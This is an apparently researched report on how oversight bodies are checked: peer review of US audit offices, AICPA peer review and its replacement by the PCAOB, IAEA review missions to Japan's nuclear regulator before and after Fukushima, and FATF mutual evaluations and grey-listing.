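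The DoD Office of Inspector General reported on 21 Defense Department audit organisations reviewed in one cycle. Sixteen passed, four passed with deficiencies, and the last presumably failed, since the scale has no other grade. Almost a quarter received less than a clean pass, so reviewers are at least willing to give bad grades when they must give a grade. Common recommendations concerned auditors' independence, planning, supervision and reporting.

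By contrast, GAO's *Peer Review* lists six rounds of reviews, for years between 2004 and 2022, all of them favourable. This does not prove that GAO's reviewers are lenient, because even with the defence organisations' 76% chance of a clean result, GAO would get six in a row about one time in five. A pass does not show that GAO is exceptional either. GAO (2023) announced its latest grade as the "highest possible rating", but three-quarters of the defence organisations received the same grade.

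GAO also has more control over its reviews than inspectors general have over theirs. The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, issues the Yellow Book (CIGIE, 2014), so GAO's foreign reviewers judge it by standards, and under a rule, that GAO wrote. Some of the standards come from outside GAO, since the 2024 edition adopts new quality management rules from the accounting profession. But a flaw in the standards could affect every government auditor in the country, and a reviewer who checks only for compliance would not notice it. GAO's reviews have also not always followed the three-year rule. GAO's list shows a six-year gap before its latest review and gives no reason.

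CIGIE's *Update of the Guide for Conducting Peer Reviews of Audit Organizations* (March 2026) replaced a checklist-based approach to reviewing inspectors general. Reviewers are now meant to assess whether an office has identified what could go wrong with its audits and acted to prevent it. This should catch more than missing paperwork, but it also leaves more to the reviewer's judgement.

The scheme needs political support. In December 2025, a coalition sued the Trump administration over what it called an illegal attempt to defund CIGIE, according to *We're Suing to Protect Independent Watchdogs* (2025) by PEER, an advocacy group and one of the plaintiffs. CIGIE still issued its new guide and a schedule for 2026–2028 a few months later. But the dispute shows how a government can weaken mutual review by cutting the funding for its coordination, without acting against any individual reviewer.

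### Scores against fixed criteria

INTOSAI also offers a more standardised assessment, the *Supreme Audit Institutions Performance Measurement Framework* (2025), or SAI PMF. It has 25 indicators in six areas, including independence, staffing and communication. Thirteen are in the area that covers audit quality and reporting. Assessors examine a sample of audit files and score the office against set criteria. Unlike in an ordinary peer review, an office that uses the whole framework cannot leave out its weak areas.

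The assessment is voluntary, and the office can still choose whether to score itself, invite peers, use another outside assessor or combine these methods. Two offices with the same score may therefore have faced very different scrutiny, and a reader needs to know who scored them before comparing them.

The criteria come mostly from INTOSAI's own professional standards. Audit offices from seven countries, including Indonesia, Zambia and Norway, helped revise the framework, and those of Cyprus and Pakistan tested the new version. INTOSAI then gave its members and development partners 90 days to comment. This process probably removed many unclear or impractical criteria, but it is less likely to have removed an error that the people consulted shared, because most of them were auditors trained in the same standards.

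### Parliaments, outside auditors and the audited

Peer review is only one of the checks on an audit office. The U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO) reports to Congress every year on how its results compare with its targets. Its internal inspector general audits parts of GAO and is also peer reviewed. In 2024, the inspector general of the Government Publishing Office, which prints federal documents, gave the GAO inspector general's office a rating of "pass", according to that office's *Peer Review Reports*. In Britain, a parliamentary commission appoints an outside auditor for the National Audit Office.

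An outside auditor can establish whether an audit office kept its own accounts properly, but not whether it overlooked waste in a hospital programme. Members of parliament can complain that reports arrive too late or are hard to follow, and can refuse to act on weak ones. They also often control the office's budget, so they can threaten its independence as well as support it.

The bodies under audit provide another check, since they know the facts and have good reason to challenge a mistaken criticism. The European Court of Auditors publishes the European Commission's replies alongside its reports, so readers can compare the two. But a ministry that has hidden a loss will not complain when the auditors fail to find it. Perhaps nobody outside the ministry knows about the loss, and a reviewer who reads only the auditors' files will probably miss it too.

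## Peer review among US accounting firms and its replacement by a public inspector

Private accounting firms audit companies listed on US stock exchanges, and investors rely on those audits without seeing the work behind them. From the late 1970s, the firms reviewed one another. Congress later gave the task to a public inspector, so researchers can compare the two systems within one profession.

The firms accepted peer review to avoid federal regulation. In 1977, after the Penn Central railway went bankrupt and several companies admitted hiding bribes to foreign officials, a Senate subcommittee considered regulating auditors. The profession's association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), offered to regulate its members itself. Charles Bowsher, who later chaired the board that oversaw the peer review programme, told the Senate in 2002 that early reviews had led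 to major improvements. He also recalled a 1978 warning that the public would probably see the reviews as "mutual back scratching".

### How the reviews worked

About 1,300 firms belonged to the programme by 2002, according to GAO's *The Accounting Profession* (2002). Together they audited more than 99% of the US companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets.

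Each firm had a review every three years. It could ask the AICPA to appoint a team, use an association of accounting firms, or choose another firm itself. Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*, studied 1,001 reviews, and in 914 of them the firm had chosen the reviewing firm itself. The AICPA did not allow two firms to review each other, and Hilary and Lennox found no pair that had done so.

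Reviewers mainly judged whether a firm had sound quality controls for its audits and followed them. They interviewed staff and read a sample of audit files, but they did not repeat the audits. Critics said that a firm could hide faults by tidying its files and coaching its staff. Reviewers also left out any audit under investigation or in litigation, as Bowsher told the Senate, although these were the most likely to contain a serious failure.

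The team then gave one of four opinions, which the AICPA published:

- *Clean*: the team found no significant weakness.
- *Unmodified, with weaknesses*: there was more than a remote possibility that the firm had broken auditing standards.
- *Modified*: the weaknesses were serious.
- *Adverse*: the weaknesses were very serious. In one such case, five of the six audits that the team examined were substandard.

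### A board without secure funding

The five-member Public Oversight Board monitored the programme on the public's behalf, and the SEC reviewed the Board's work. But the accounting firms funded the Board through their membership dues, and they used that funding as leverage when the Board wanted to look more closely.

In December 1999, the SEC's chief accountant asked the Public Oversight Board to check whether the firms were obeying the rules that keep auditors independent of their clients. A few weeks later, the SEC announced that an internal investigation at PricewaterhouseCoopers had found more than 8,000 violations of those rules. The Board began work, but in May 2000 the AICPA section that ran peer review refused to pay for it, according to the Board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002). The five largest firms then agreed to a more limited check. By January 2002, they had not supplied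 documents that the Board had requested in July 2001, and the check never took place.

The AICPA also rejected an expert panel's proposal to treat the Board as the reviewers' main client. The panel wanted reviewers to think of the public's interests and not only those of the firm they were visiting. It also thought the quality control standards were so general that firms with weaker practices could still pass.

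### Deloitte's review of Andersen

Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron. In November 2001, Enron announced that it would correct its accounts for 1997 to 2000 and the first half of 2001, and it filed for bankruptcy in December. At the time, Deloitte & Touche was completing its peer review of Andersen, which took place every three years.

Because of Enron, Deloitte extended the review to Andersen's Houston office, which had audited Enron. It also examined Andersen's policies and training on the kinds of transaction involved, such as dealings with the special companies Enron kept off its balance sheet. The oversight board sent its own staff to observe the review, including in Houston.

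Andersen announced in early January 2002 that it had passed Deloitte's peer review. Deloitte had reviewed 240 audits and found "reasonable assurance" that Andersen's quality controls met professional standards, as the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen's Audit Standards Pass Review* reported. Deloitte criticized the documentation of some procedures, communication with clients' audit committees and the written statements that auditors obtain from managers, according to Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002). Soon afterwards, Andersen admitted that it had shredded Enron documents.

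This does not prove that Deloitte was careless or protecting a colleague. Deloitte was judging a system that covered a very large number of audits, and a firm with adequate procedures can still carry out one disastrous audit. The programme's rules probably also kept the reviewers from seeing the Enron files. But these limits meant that readers could learn little from the review about the audit that mattered most. Oversight by the Board's staff did not help either, because they were overseeing a review of the wrong thing.

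SEC staff had earlier written in a report that reviews of the largest firms often contained major mistakes, which the final assessments tended to ignore. The SEC abandoned the report after its chairman changed in August 2001, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, as summarised in CNN/Money's *SEC cut accounting report* (2002). Without the report, outsiders cannot tell how strong the evidence was.

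On 20 January 2002, the Board voted to dissolve itself. It objected that the SEC had worked with the AICPA and the largest firms to plan its replacement without consulting it. The Board proposed a new institute whose employees would review the largest firms every year. Smaller firms would still have peer reviewers, but the institute would choose and pay those reviewers. Congress went further with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), whose employees inspect large and small firms alike.

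### What clients did with the opinions

Hilary and Lennox tested whether companies took notice of peer opinions, which they would have had little reason to do if the firms were only flattering each other. They counted the listed clients that each firm gained and lost in the year after the firm received its opinion. They used reviews from 1997 to 2003 and left out Andersen because Enron would have distorted the result.

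| Opinion | Number of firms | Average net change in clients |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 453 | +3.5% |
| Unmodified, with weaknesses | 507 | −0.3% |
| Modified or adverse | 41 | −6.8% |

The pattern held after Hilary and Lennox allowed for differences in firm size, litigation and earlier changes in clients. Two further results suggest that clients were responding to the opinions rather than leaving firms they already knew to be bad. The opinions had no significant relation to client gains and losses in the year before their release, and clients reacted only to weaknesses they could not have seen for themselves.

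Firms with clean peer review opinions were also less likely to have audited a company that the SEC later accused of publishing misleading accounts. However, the SEC may have used the opinions to decide whom to investigate, so its accusations were not necessarily independent evidence that the opinions were accurate.

The results suggest that reviewers could tell better firms from worse ones, but they may have missed many serious faults, since only 4% of firms received a modified or adverse opinion. Of the 41 firms that received such an opinion, 12 lost clients on balance, 2 gained some and 27 saw no net change, though some of those 27 may have had no listed clients to lose.

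Most of the firms were also small. The median firm had 25 staff and one listed client, and only seven of the 1,001 were national firms. Hilary and Lennox found no sign that clients reacted differently to opinions on larger firms, but seven is too few to tell whether reviews worked at the national firms, where a failure could do the most harm.

### The public inspector compared

The PCAOB's design removed several weaknesses of peer review. Accounting firms cannot choose their inspectors, and the inspectors have no current ties to them. Listed companies pay for the inspections through a compulsory fee, so the accounting firms cannot cut off the money. The SEC appoints the PCAOB's board and approves its budget. Each year the PCAOB inspects firms with at least 100 listed clients, and it inspects smaller firms every three years. Critics worried that the inspectors would know less than the practising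 auditors who had done peer reviews, but in 2004 the inspectors had an average of 12 years' experience in public practice.

Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the auditors*, compared 545 PCAOB reports with 1,982 peer reviews, again by following clients for a year.

| Report | Firms that gained clients on balance | Firms that lost clients on balance |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review, clean | 16.6% | 8.0% |
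| Peer review, modified or adverse | 6.2% | 26.6% |
| PCAOB, no weakness | 21.4% | 10.9% |
| PCAOB, several weaknesses | 32.2% | 34.2% |

Clients clearly responded to peer reviews. Firms with good PCAOB reports also did somewhat better than firms with bad ones, but the difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance. The study therefore found no good evidence that clients used the inspector's reports, though it did not show that they ignored them.

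The most likely reason is secrecy. Under Sarbanes–Oxley, the PCAOB may not publish its criticisms of a firm's quality controls if the firm corrects the problems within 12 months. Its reports also give no overall grade. Lennox and Pittman found that clients had paid particular attention to both the criticisms and the grade in peer reviews. The inspectors could tell the public less than peer reviewers had, even though they may well have known more about the firms.

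The PCAOB seems to have trusted the peers' opinions. It tended to inspect firms with poor opinions first. Among firms inspected in 2004 that had an earlier peer review, 12% had received a modified or adverse opinion, compared with 3% in 2005 and none in 2006 or 2007. Its inspectors also reported more weaknesses at firms with worse peer opinions. This is the closest thing to an outside check on the old system, but inspectors who had read a bad opinion may have looked harder for weaknesses.

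Lennox and Pittman also found strong evidence that firms shopped for lenient reviewers. After a modified or adverse opinion, 18 of 26 firms (69%) had a different reviewer the next time, compared with 283 of 881 (32%) after a better opinion. A reviewer who hoped for repeat business had an obvious reason to be lenient, though some firms may have switched to get a fresh view of their problems. Once PCAOB inspections began, firms with bad opinions were also more likely to leave the peer review programme.

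### Whether inspections improved audits

Clients' reactions to a report measure its value only indirectly, because an inspector can improve audits without telling anyone which firms are bad. In a study of 316 PCAOB reports on small firms, Hermanson and colleagues found 22 cases in which an inspection had led a client to correct its published accounts. Gunny and Zhang's study favours the inspector, because it found that a firm's clients had less reliable earnings figures if the PCAOB had reported accounting violations, but found no such link with peer reviews. Casterella and colleagues, however, used an insurer's private data to show that firms with bad peer opinions overworked their staff and took on riskier clients.

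A research review published on a London School of Economics blog concludes that both peer review and public inspection improved audits overall. It is hard to say how much of any improvement after 2002 was due to inspections, because Sarbanes–Oxley also made executives certify their companies' accounts and tightened other rules at the same time.

In 2025, the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB. The Senate dropped the plan, but the SEC has since replaced all but one member of the board and cut its budget and staff. The share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies at the four largest firms fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). The changes at the PCAOB make it hard to tell whether audits improved or inspections became more lenient. Firms can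 challenge draft findings confidentially, so the public cannot see whether the board or the SEC removed any. The question of who checks the checkers therefore now applies to the SEC.

### Firms compete, but regulators do not

Accounting firms competed with each other for clients, which gave them a reason to be strict that public regulators lack. Hilary and Lennox found that reviewers gave less favourable opinions to their competitors. They counted two firms as competitors if they were near each other or were both national firms. The effect was stronger for firms within 50 miles than for those within 150. Hilary and Lennox read the replies of all the reviewed firms and found that none disputed its review, so it seems more likely that reviewers with nothing to gain overlooked weaknesses than that competitors exaggerated them to win clients.

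Regulators are in the same position as those other reviewers. If Norway's audit office exposed a grave fault at the GAO, it would not win the job of auditing the US government. The GAO would not lose any clients either, because Congress could not hire Norway's office instead. The finding that peer opinions were informative may therefore overstate how much reviews among regulators would reveal.

Some of the lessons do not depend on competition. Teams that the AICPA appointed were harsher than other reviewers, though they carried out only 14 reviews. Firms that could choose their own reviewers often replaced critical ones, and national audit offices can usually choose theirs too. Like the largest accounting firms, regulators have very few peers with the experience to review them. Deloitte had also reviewed Andersen in 1998 and reported no problems.

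Publishing review results matters for regulators as well. Clients used peer opinions because they could read a plain grade and a list of weaknesses. If a parliament or ministry received the same information about a regulator, it could not switch to another one, but it could demand corrections, change the law or replace the people in charge.

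## Peer missions to nuclear safety regulators, before and after Fukushima

Like audit offices, nuclear safety regulators have no clients to lose after a bad review, but their mistakes can do far more harm. In 2007, foreign colleagues reviewed Japan's nuclear regulator. Less than four years later, three reactors melted down at the Fukushima Daiichi power plant. The reviewers' report is public, and several inquiries later examined the same regulator, so anyone can compare the two sets of findings.

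### How a mission works

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation, writes safety standards for nuclear activities and sends teams to check national regulators against them. It launched these missions, called the Integrated Regulatory Review Service, in 2006 and reached the 100th in 2018 (IAEA, 2018). In November 2026, a team found that Jordan had a "well-established" regulatory framework and suggested improvements (World Nuclear News, *IAEA reviews Jordan's nuclear regulatory framework*, 2026).

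A mission takes place only if a government requests one, and the government can limit what it covers. The host regulator first assesses itself with an IAEA questionnaire and sends the team its laws and internal documents. The team, mostly senior officials from other countries' regulators, then interviews staff and watches an inspection. It gives the host a draft report and considers the host's comments before finishing it.

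The report contains recommendations, suggestions and good practices. A recommendation generally means the country falls short of an IAEA standard, while a suggestion identifies a possible improvement. A good practice is something other regulators could copy. There is no overall grade, and the IAEA warns readers not to compare countries by the number of findings. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) describes the service as "neither an inspection nor an audit" but a way for regulators to learn from each other.

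The host country decides whether to publish the report. Lithuania's regulator, VATESI, published its report less than two months after the mission (*Report of the IRRS mission to Lithuania published*, 2026). The IAEA also announces some of the main findings when a mission ends. After one visit to China, for example, it said the regulator's staffing had to keep up with a fast-growing industry, according to World Nuclear News' *Chinese regulator must keep up with nuclear expansion, says IAEA*.

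The host does not have to follow the advice. The host draws up an action plan, and IAEA guidelines call for a follow-up mission two to four years later, according to JAIF, a Japanese nuclear industry association. But the host has to request that mission too. The IAEA cannot penalise a regulator that does nothing, whereas countries that do badly in mutual evaluations of their money-laundering controls can face penalties. A Japanese government inquiry noted in *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents* (Cabinet Secretariat of Japan) that countries do not even have to adopt the IAEA's standards in their own regulations.

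### Six days in Japan

Ten experts from nine countries reviewed Japan's regulator from 25 to 30 June 2007. André-Claude Lacoste, the head of France's nuclear regulator, led the team. At Japan's request, the team looked only at nuclear power plants and left out radiation protection. It made 10 recommendations and 18 suggestions, and listed 17 good practices.

The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy, part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, both of which promoted nuclear power. The IAEA's standard required a regulator to be "effectively independent" of any body that promoted nuclear power. The reviewers pointed out that the law required the minister to put safety first if it conflicted with promotion. They concluded that NISA was effectively independent and met the standard, and suggested only that the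 legislation could reflect this "more clearly in future".

They also thought that NISA's programme for managing its relations with the public and the companies it regulated reflected "best practice". If anything, they had the impression that NISA was too domineering and overruled the companies instead of listening to them. They suggested that it build more mutual understanding and trust.

The reviewers were firmer about inspections. The law allowed inspections only in certain periods. At other times, inspectors could enter a plant, but some of their work there depended on a "gentlemen's agreement" with the operator. The reviewers recommended giving inspectors the authority to inspect, interview people and see documents at any time.

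### What became of the advice

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power supply that Fukushima Daiichi needed to cool its reactors. The IAEA examined why Japan had been unprepared in *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), to which about 180 experts from 42 countries contributed. By the time of the accident, little had come of the main advice from 2007:

| Advice in 2007 | Form | Position in March 2011 |
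|---|---|---|
| Let inspectors work at any time | Recommendation | The law still restricted them |
| Clarify the roles of NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission, which double-checked its work | Recommendation | The division of responsibilities was still complex and unclear |
| Keep developing a systematic approach to accidents more severe than a plant's design allows for | Suggestion | Operators' precautions were still voluntary |
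| Make operators' ten-yearly safety reviews more focused, with a summary report to NISA | Suggestion | Operators still did not have to submit the results |
| Reconsider moving staff to new jobs every two or three years | Suggestion | The practice continued |

Japan had not requested a follow-up mission either, according to the Atomic Energy Society of Japan. The society cited Sweden as a better example. After an inadequate safety review there, the head of the nuclear regulator invited outsiders to examine the regulator's ability to do such reviews, and then took their advice.

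The suggestion about severe accidents was the most relevant to Fukushima. In 1992, the Nuclear Safety Commission had declared such accidents so unlikely that they "could not occur from an engineering viewpoint", and it left precautions to the operators. Risk calculations seemed to support this view, but they covered only equipment failures and human errors inside the plant, not earthquakes or tsunamis. The IAEA's experts found that the 2007 suggestion did not appear to have led to any further effort. This may have been partly because the reviewers asked NISA to "continue to develop" its approach, which allowed officials to reply that they were already doing so.

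The reviewers also overlooked that Japanese operators were not reassessing natural hazards in their ten-yearly reviews, although IAEA guidance recommends it. The 2007 team wanted those reviews to be more focused but concluded that "all important safety elements" regularly received attention, and none of its 45 findings mentions tsunamis.

The original permit for Fukushima Daiichi assumed a maximum tsunami height of 3.1 metres. The plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), voluntarily raised the figure after a reassessment in 2002. NISA asked for another reassessment in 2006, but TEPCO had not finished it when a wave more than four times the original figure flooded the site.

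Like the foreign regulators, Japanese seismologists underestimated the danger. The government inquiry found that they had generally not expected a magnitude 9 earthquake in the area. However, a government research body had warned in 2002 that a large earthquake of a kind that causes tsunamis could happen anywhere along that stretch of the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima.

### What the inquiries found

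Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed a commission of ten people, including doctors, lawyers, a seismologist and a journalist. After 900 hours of hearings, they concluded that the relationship between NISA and TEPCO amounted to "regulatory capture", in which a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*. Utility Week's *Fukushima report damns industry regulators and safety culture for manmade disaster* reports that the commission called the causes of the accident "all foreseeable" and found that NISA had gone along with TEPCO's decision not to make safety upgrades.

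The foreign peers had described almost the opposite, a domineering regulator. Both accounts could be partly right, because a regulator can overrule companies on many small technical points and still give in to them on expensive ones. But of these two failings, only giving in would leave a plant unprotected against a tsunami.

The commission's first recommendation was that the Diet monitor the nuclear regulator, according to the Cabinet Office of Japan. The commission therefore wanted a superior body to do the monitoring that NISA's foreign peers had not done.

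The IAEA's 2015 report also rejected the 2007 verdict. It concluded that, "in retrospect", NISA had lacked legal independence because it answered to a minister who was also responsible for national policy on using nuclear energy. According to the report, plant operators' repeated falsification of data showed how unclear NISA's authority was.

Hindsight made these judgements easier, and the Diet's commission had far more time than a team that stayed six days. But the 2007 reviewers already knew that NISA belonged to the ministry and that operators had falsified data, since their report described both.

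### The 2016 mission and the inspection law

In 2012, Japan replaced NISA with the independent Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). A team of 19 experts from 17 countries and five IAEA staff reviewed it for 12 days in January 2016, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Philippe Jamet, a commissioner at the French regulator, led the team. He had also given the closing remarks for the 2007 mission, as an IAEA official, which suggests that the pool of reviewers is small.

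The team praised Japan for quickly creating an independent and transparent regulator, but it criticised the inspection system. Jamet called the rules "very complex and very rigid" and said they kept inspectors from moving freely around plants or responding quickly to problems (Claims Journal, *More Room for Improvement in Japan Nuclear Safety*, 2016). A Japanese regulator who assisted the mission acknowledged that the IAEA had raised the issue in 2007 and that Japan had never acted on it (Phys.org, *IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law*, 2016).

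Inspections averaged 168 hours a year at each Japanese plant, compared with 2,000 in the United States, according to Insurance Journal (2016). Japanese inspectors received a two-week basic course, while American inspectors trained for two years.

The IAEA delivered its report, with 13 recommendations and 13 suggestions, in April 2016, and this time Japan acted. Within days, the NRA announced that it would revise the law, nearly double its inspection staff and send some inspectors to the US for training, according to Insurance Journal's *Japan Aims to Beef up Nuke Safety Check Competency After Bad Review* (2016). The Diet amended the law in 2017.

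A follow-up team found in January 2020 that the NRA had gained wider access to plants, including the right to arrive unannounced, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA notes strengthened safety inspections in Japan*. The team could not yet judge how well the new system worked because it would not take full effect until April. Another team visited in January and February 2026, and the NRA published that team's report in May on a page titled *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA*.

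### Missed, or mentioned too politely

The 2007 reviewers found the fault in Japan's inspections, explained what power the inspectors lacked and made a recommendation, which NISA was free to ignore. Nine years later, another team made much the same criticism and Japan responded, although the IAEA still had no power to compel it. Japan acted this time because its new regulator, the NRA, admitted the problem and a recent disaster had shown that safety rules mattered. The peer advice probably helped the NRA to argue for a new law.

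The reviewers either missed NISA's lack of independence or described it too mildly for the report to convey it. Their remark about legislation could have been a diplomatic hint, since a law that already works well needs little clarifying. But they also wrote that NISA met the standard, so a minister reading the report would have had no reason to remove NISA from the ministry. Their worry that NISA was too hard on the companies suggests that they missed the problem rather than played it down. Politeness also probably does not explain why they made no finding on tsunamis, because they criticised Japan on other technical matters.

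The mission's design made such misjudgements more likely. The team started from NISA's self-assessment and had little time to test it. When planning the visit, the IAEA and NISA had considered meetings with local governments and campaign groups, but the published list of visits includes neither. The reviewers met officials, an academic adviser and industry representatives instead. People living near the plants might have had a different view of how NISA treated the companies.

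The standard also left room for error, because a reviewer can judge a regulator "effectively" independent from the way its officials describe their work, without asking who controls their careers and budget. Reviewers and the regulators they reviewed also worked together on such standards. According to the Cabinet Secretariat of Japan, Lacoste chaired the IAEA's safety standards commission in June 2011, and NISA's deputy director-general was a member. This made it more likely that they would make the same mistakes, though it does not show that they agreed to be lenient.

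### Firmer rules after the accident

Six months after the accident, the IAEA's member states unanimously endorsed an action plan that included peer reviews. In it, they asked countries with nuclear power plants to host regular missions, each with a follow-up within three years, but left both voluntary.

In 2024, the IAEA let an outside team review how it regulates radiation safety in its own work, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time* (2024). The team did not examine whether IAEA missions find the serious faults in national regulators.

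The European Union made peer review compulsory. A 2009 directive already required member states to assess their nuclear regulators at least every ten years and invite an international peer review. In 2014, an amended directive kept this duty and added reviews, described in ENSREG's *Topical Peer Reviews*, in which experts from the member states examine one safety topic across the EU at least every six years. The first, which began in 2017, covered the ageing of plants, and the second covered fire protection. After an accident that requires emergency measures outside the plant, the country concerned must also invite a peer review without undue delay.

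An EU government therefore cannot avoid reviews indefinitely by not requesting them. It can still reject advice about its regulator, because the directive requires it to invite peer reviewers and report the outcome, but not to adopt every recommendation.

The directive requires a regulator to be functionally separate from any body that promotes nuclear energy, whereas the 2007 team excused the weakness of that separation in Japan. The European Commission can take a government to court for breaking this rule, even if its peer reviews have been favourable.

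## Mutual evaluation of countries' controls on money laundering

A government can decline an IAEA mission to its nuclear regulator or ignore the advice, but it has much less freedom when foreign officials evaluate its controls on money laundering (disguising criminal profits as legal income). The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) organises these "mutual evaluations", publishes the grades and keeps two public lists of countries with serious gaps. FATF cannot fine or sue a government, but banks and investors watch the lists, so a listed country can lose foreign money. Some proposals for overseeing AI take FATF as their model.

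The G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other countries founded FATF (Lagarda and Verastegui, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, 2026). It now has about 40 members. Regional bodies apply the same standards elsewhere, and the whole network covers more than 200 jurisdictions (FATF, 2025).

### Grades for laws and grades for results

Each evaluation produces two sets of grades, one of which covers the law. Under FATF's 40 Recommendations, a country must, for example, make financing terrorism a crime and require banks to identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious payments. Assessors grade the country on each Recommendation as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant.

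The other set covers 11 outcomes, such as whether the authorities prosecute money launderers and whether criminals can hide behind anonymous companies. Its grades are high, substantial, moderate and low. A country with an excellent law that its police never use should score well on the law and badly on outcomes.

### From documents to a published report

FATF (2024) sets out the procedure in detail, though the organization amended the rules again in June 2026. An assessment team usually has five or six assessors, mostly officials from member countries, with at least one specialist each in law, finance and law enforcement. Every member must supply staff, and FATF will charge those that have not contributed their share by June 2031.

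Seven months before the visit, the country sends the team information about its laws and risks. FATF also asks other countries what the country is like to work with. A foreign prosecutor may know, for instance, that the country takes two years to answer a request for bank records. Such feedback is better evidence than a self-assessment because it comes from people who have depended on the country's work. However, FATF shows all the feedback to the country under evaluation, so a neighbour that values good relations may withhold complaints.

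The assessors review the country's laws from documents and use the visit, which lasts about 13 to 16 working days, mainly to examine results. The country has to demonstrate that its system works. The team also meets banks and other businesses, without officials in the room if they might keep people from speaking freely.

FATF's permanent staff, the secretariat, check that the assessors interpret the standards as FATF has before. Reviewers (usually three) from countries other than the assessors' own then look for errors and inconsistencies in the second draft. The assessors must answer the reviewers' substantive comments but can reject them. These checks make two similar countries less likely to receive different grades. They can also spread errors, because a mistaken interpretation in one report becomes a precedent for the next.

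All members receive the draft six weeks before they meet to discuss it. The debate takes three to four hours and normally covers five to seven disputed issues. After the members adopt the report, countries throughout the network have two weeks to point out serious faults. If at least two countries point out the same fault, FATF considers whether to correct the report before publication.

FATF publishes every report, usually within six weeks of adopting it, whereas accreditation bodies keep theirs confidential. A country that does not allow timely publication faces a review that can lead to the country being listed.

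### What happens after a bad report

The grades determine how closely FATF follows a country afterwards:

| Type of follow-up | Examples of grades that lead to it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | Mostly good grades | The country reports on its own progress after three years |
| Enhanced | One "non-compliant" for law, or one "low" for results | Foreign experts check its progress after three years |
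| Review for possible listing | 15 of the 40 grades for law in the bottom two categories, or six of the 11 outcomes "low" | The country usually has one year to fix the main problems |

If a country still has important gaps at the end of its year under review for listing, FATF agrees a plan with it, seeks a commitment from its political leaders and publicly adds it to the "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring. A country leaves the list by completing the plan and receiving a visit, normally of two days, to confirm that the reforms are in place.

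The "black list" is for countries that refuse to cooperate or fail to make enough progress. FATF asks its members to make banks take extra care with all these countries and, in the worst cases, to apply countermeasures, according to *International cooperation* (2026), a page from Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA.

On 30 October 2026, FATF took Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco off the grey list (Newsroom America, *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List*, 2026). Iran, North Korea and Myanmar remained on the black list. In February, FATF had announced the addition of Kuwait and Papua New Guinea to the grey list (FATF, 2026). It later added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina, according to the US Treasury (2026).

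### Why a warning costs money

A bank that handles money from a grey-listed country has to explain to its own regulator how it manages the risk, although grey-listing does not forbid any payment. The extra checks may cost more than the business is worth, and some banks drop their customers in such countries. The US Treasury's financial crime office passed the October announcement on to American banks and told them to consider FATF's position when reviewing their own policies. Investors may also use the list as a quick guide to risk.

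In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, Kida and Paetzold (2021) tried to measure how much damage listing does, using quarterly data on 89 mainly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. Countries with weak controls often have other problems that put off investors, so a simple comparison of listed and unlisted countries would wrongly attribute the effects of those problems to the list.

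Kida and Paetzold considered 2,842 possible control variables, including exchange rates, credit ratings, American interest rates and combinations of these. They used lasso, a machine-learning method, to pick out the variables that best predicted capital inflows, and then those that best predicted grey-listing. They put both sets into an ordinary regression to estimate the effect of grey-listing on capital inflows.

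Inflows were lower by an estimated 7.6% of GDP (95% confidence interval: 4.6% to 10.5%) from three quarters before the announcement to three quarters after it. For a country with an annual GDP of $100 billion, this would mean a loss of about $1.9 billion per quarter. During the global financial crisis, only a quarter of emerging and developing countries had a larger quarterly decline.

The exact figure is uncertain. Missing data reduced the sample to 81 countries, 28 of which FATF had grey-listed, and listings made up only 0.7% of the observations. The estimate falls to 4.8% if the period covers one quarter on each side of the announcement and rises to 8.2% if it covers four. Lasso can also select only from measured variables, so if a banking scandal both frightened investors and drew FATF's attention, some of its effect could still be counted as an effect of listing.

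Lagarda and Verastegui, writing for the Inter-American Development Bank, also looked for a sudden change when FATF published its decision. A country's institutions do not usually get much worse overnight, so a sharp drop at that date more likely reflects the announcement. They found that inflows as a share of GDP fell by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Their estimates over longer periods range from 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, at most about a third of the IMF paper's figure. Their estimates may be lower partly because they tried to exclude what banks and investors had already done during the evaluation.

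Removal from the list reversed only 40% to 70% of the effect. Lagarda and Verastegui suggest that rebuilding a relationship takes banks more time and money than ending one. A country can therefore still be harmed by its listing after FATF agrees that it has corrected the faults.

Earlier research gave mixed results. Kudrle found little effect on bank flows to and from 38 tax havens, while Collin and colleagues found that listed countries received 7% to 10% fewer international payments. The newer studies make it likely that listing reduces inflows, but they don't show that anyone can predict the loss for a particular country.

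### How listing changes laws

In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), the political scientist Julia Morse attributes FATF's influence to what she calls market enforcement. She argues that banks and investors may restrict a listed country's access to capital, which gives its government a reason to comply. This works only if banks and investors regard FATF as a credible judge and the country is competing for their money.

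Morse found that countries listed by FATF were faster than others to make financing terrorism a crime in the way FATF recommends. In a separate test of 39 countries, ten of them listed, she estimated that listing reduced bank inflows by 15% to 16%. Her book, *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022), concludes that FATF has drastically changed domestic policy by enlisting banks in this way.

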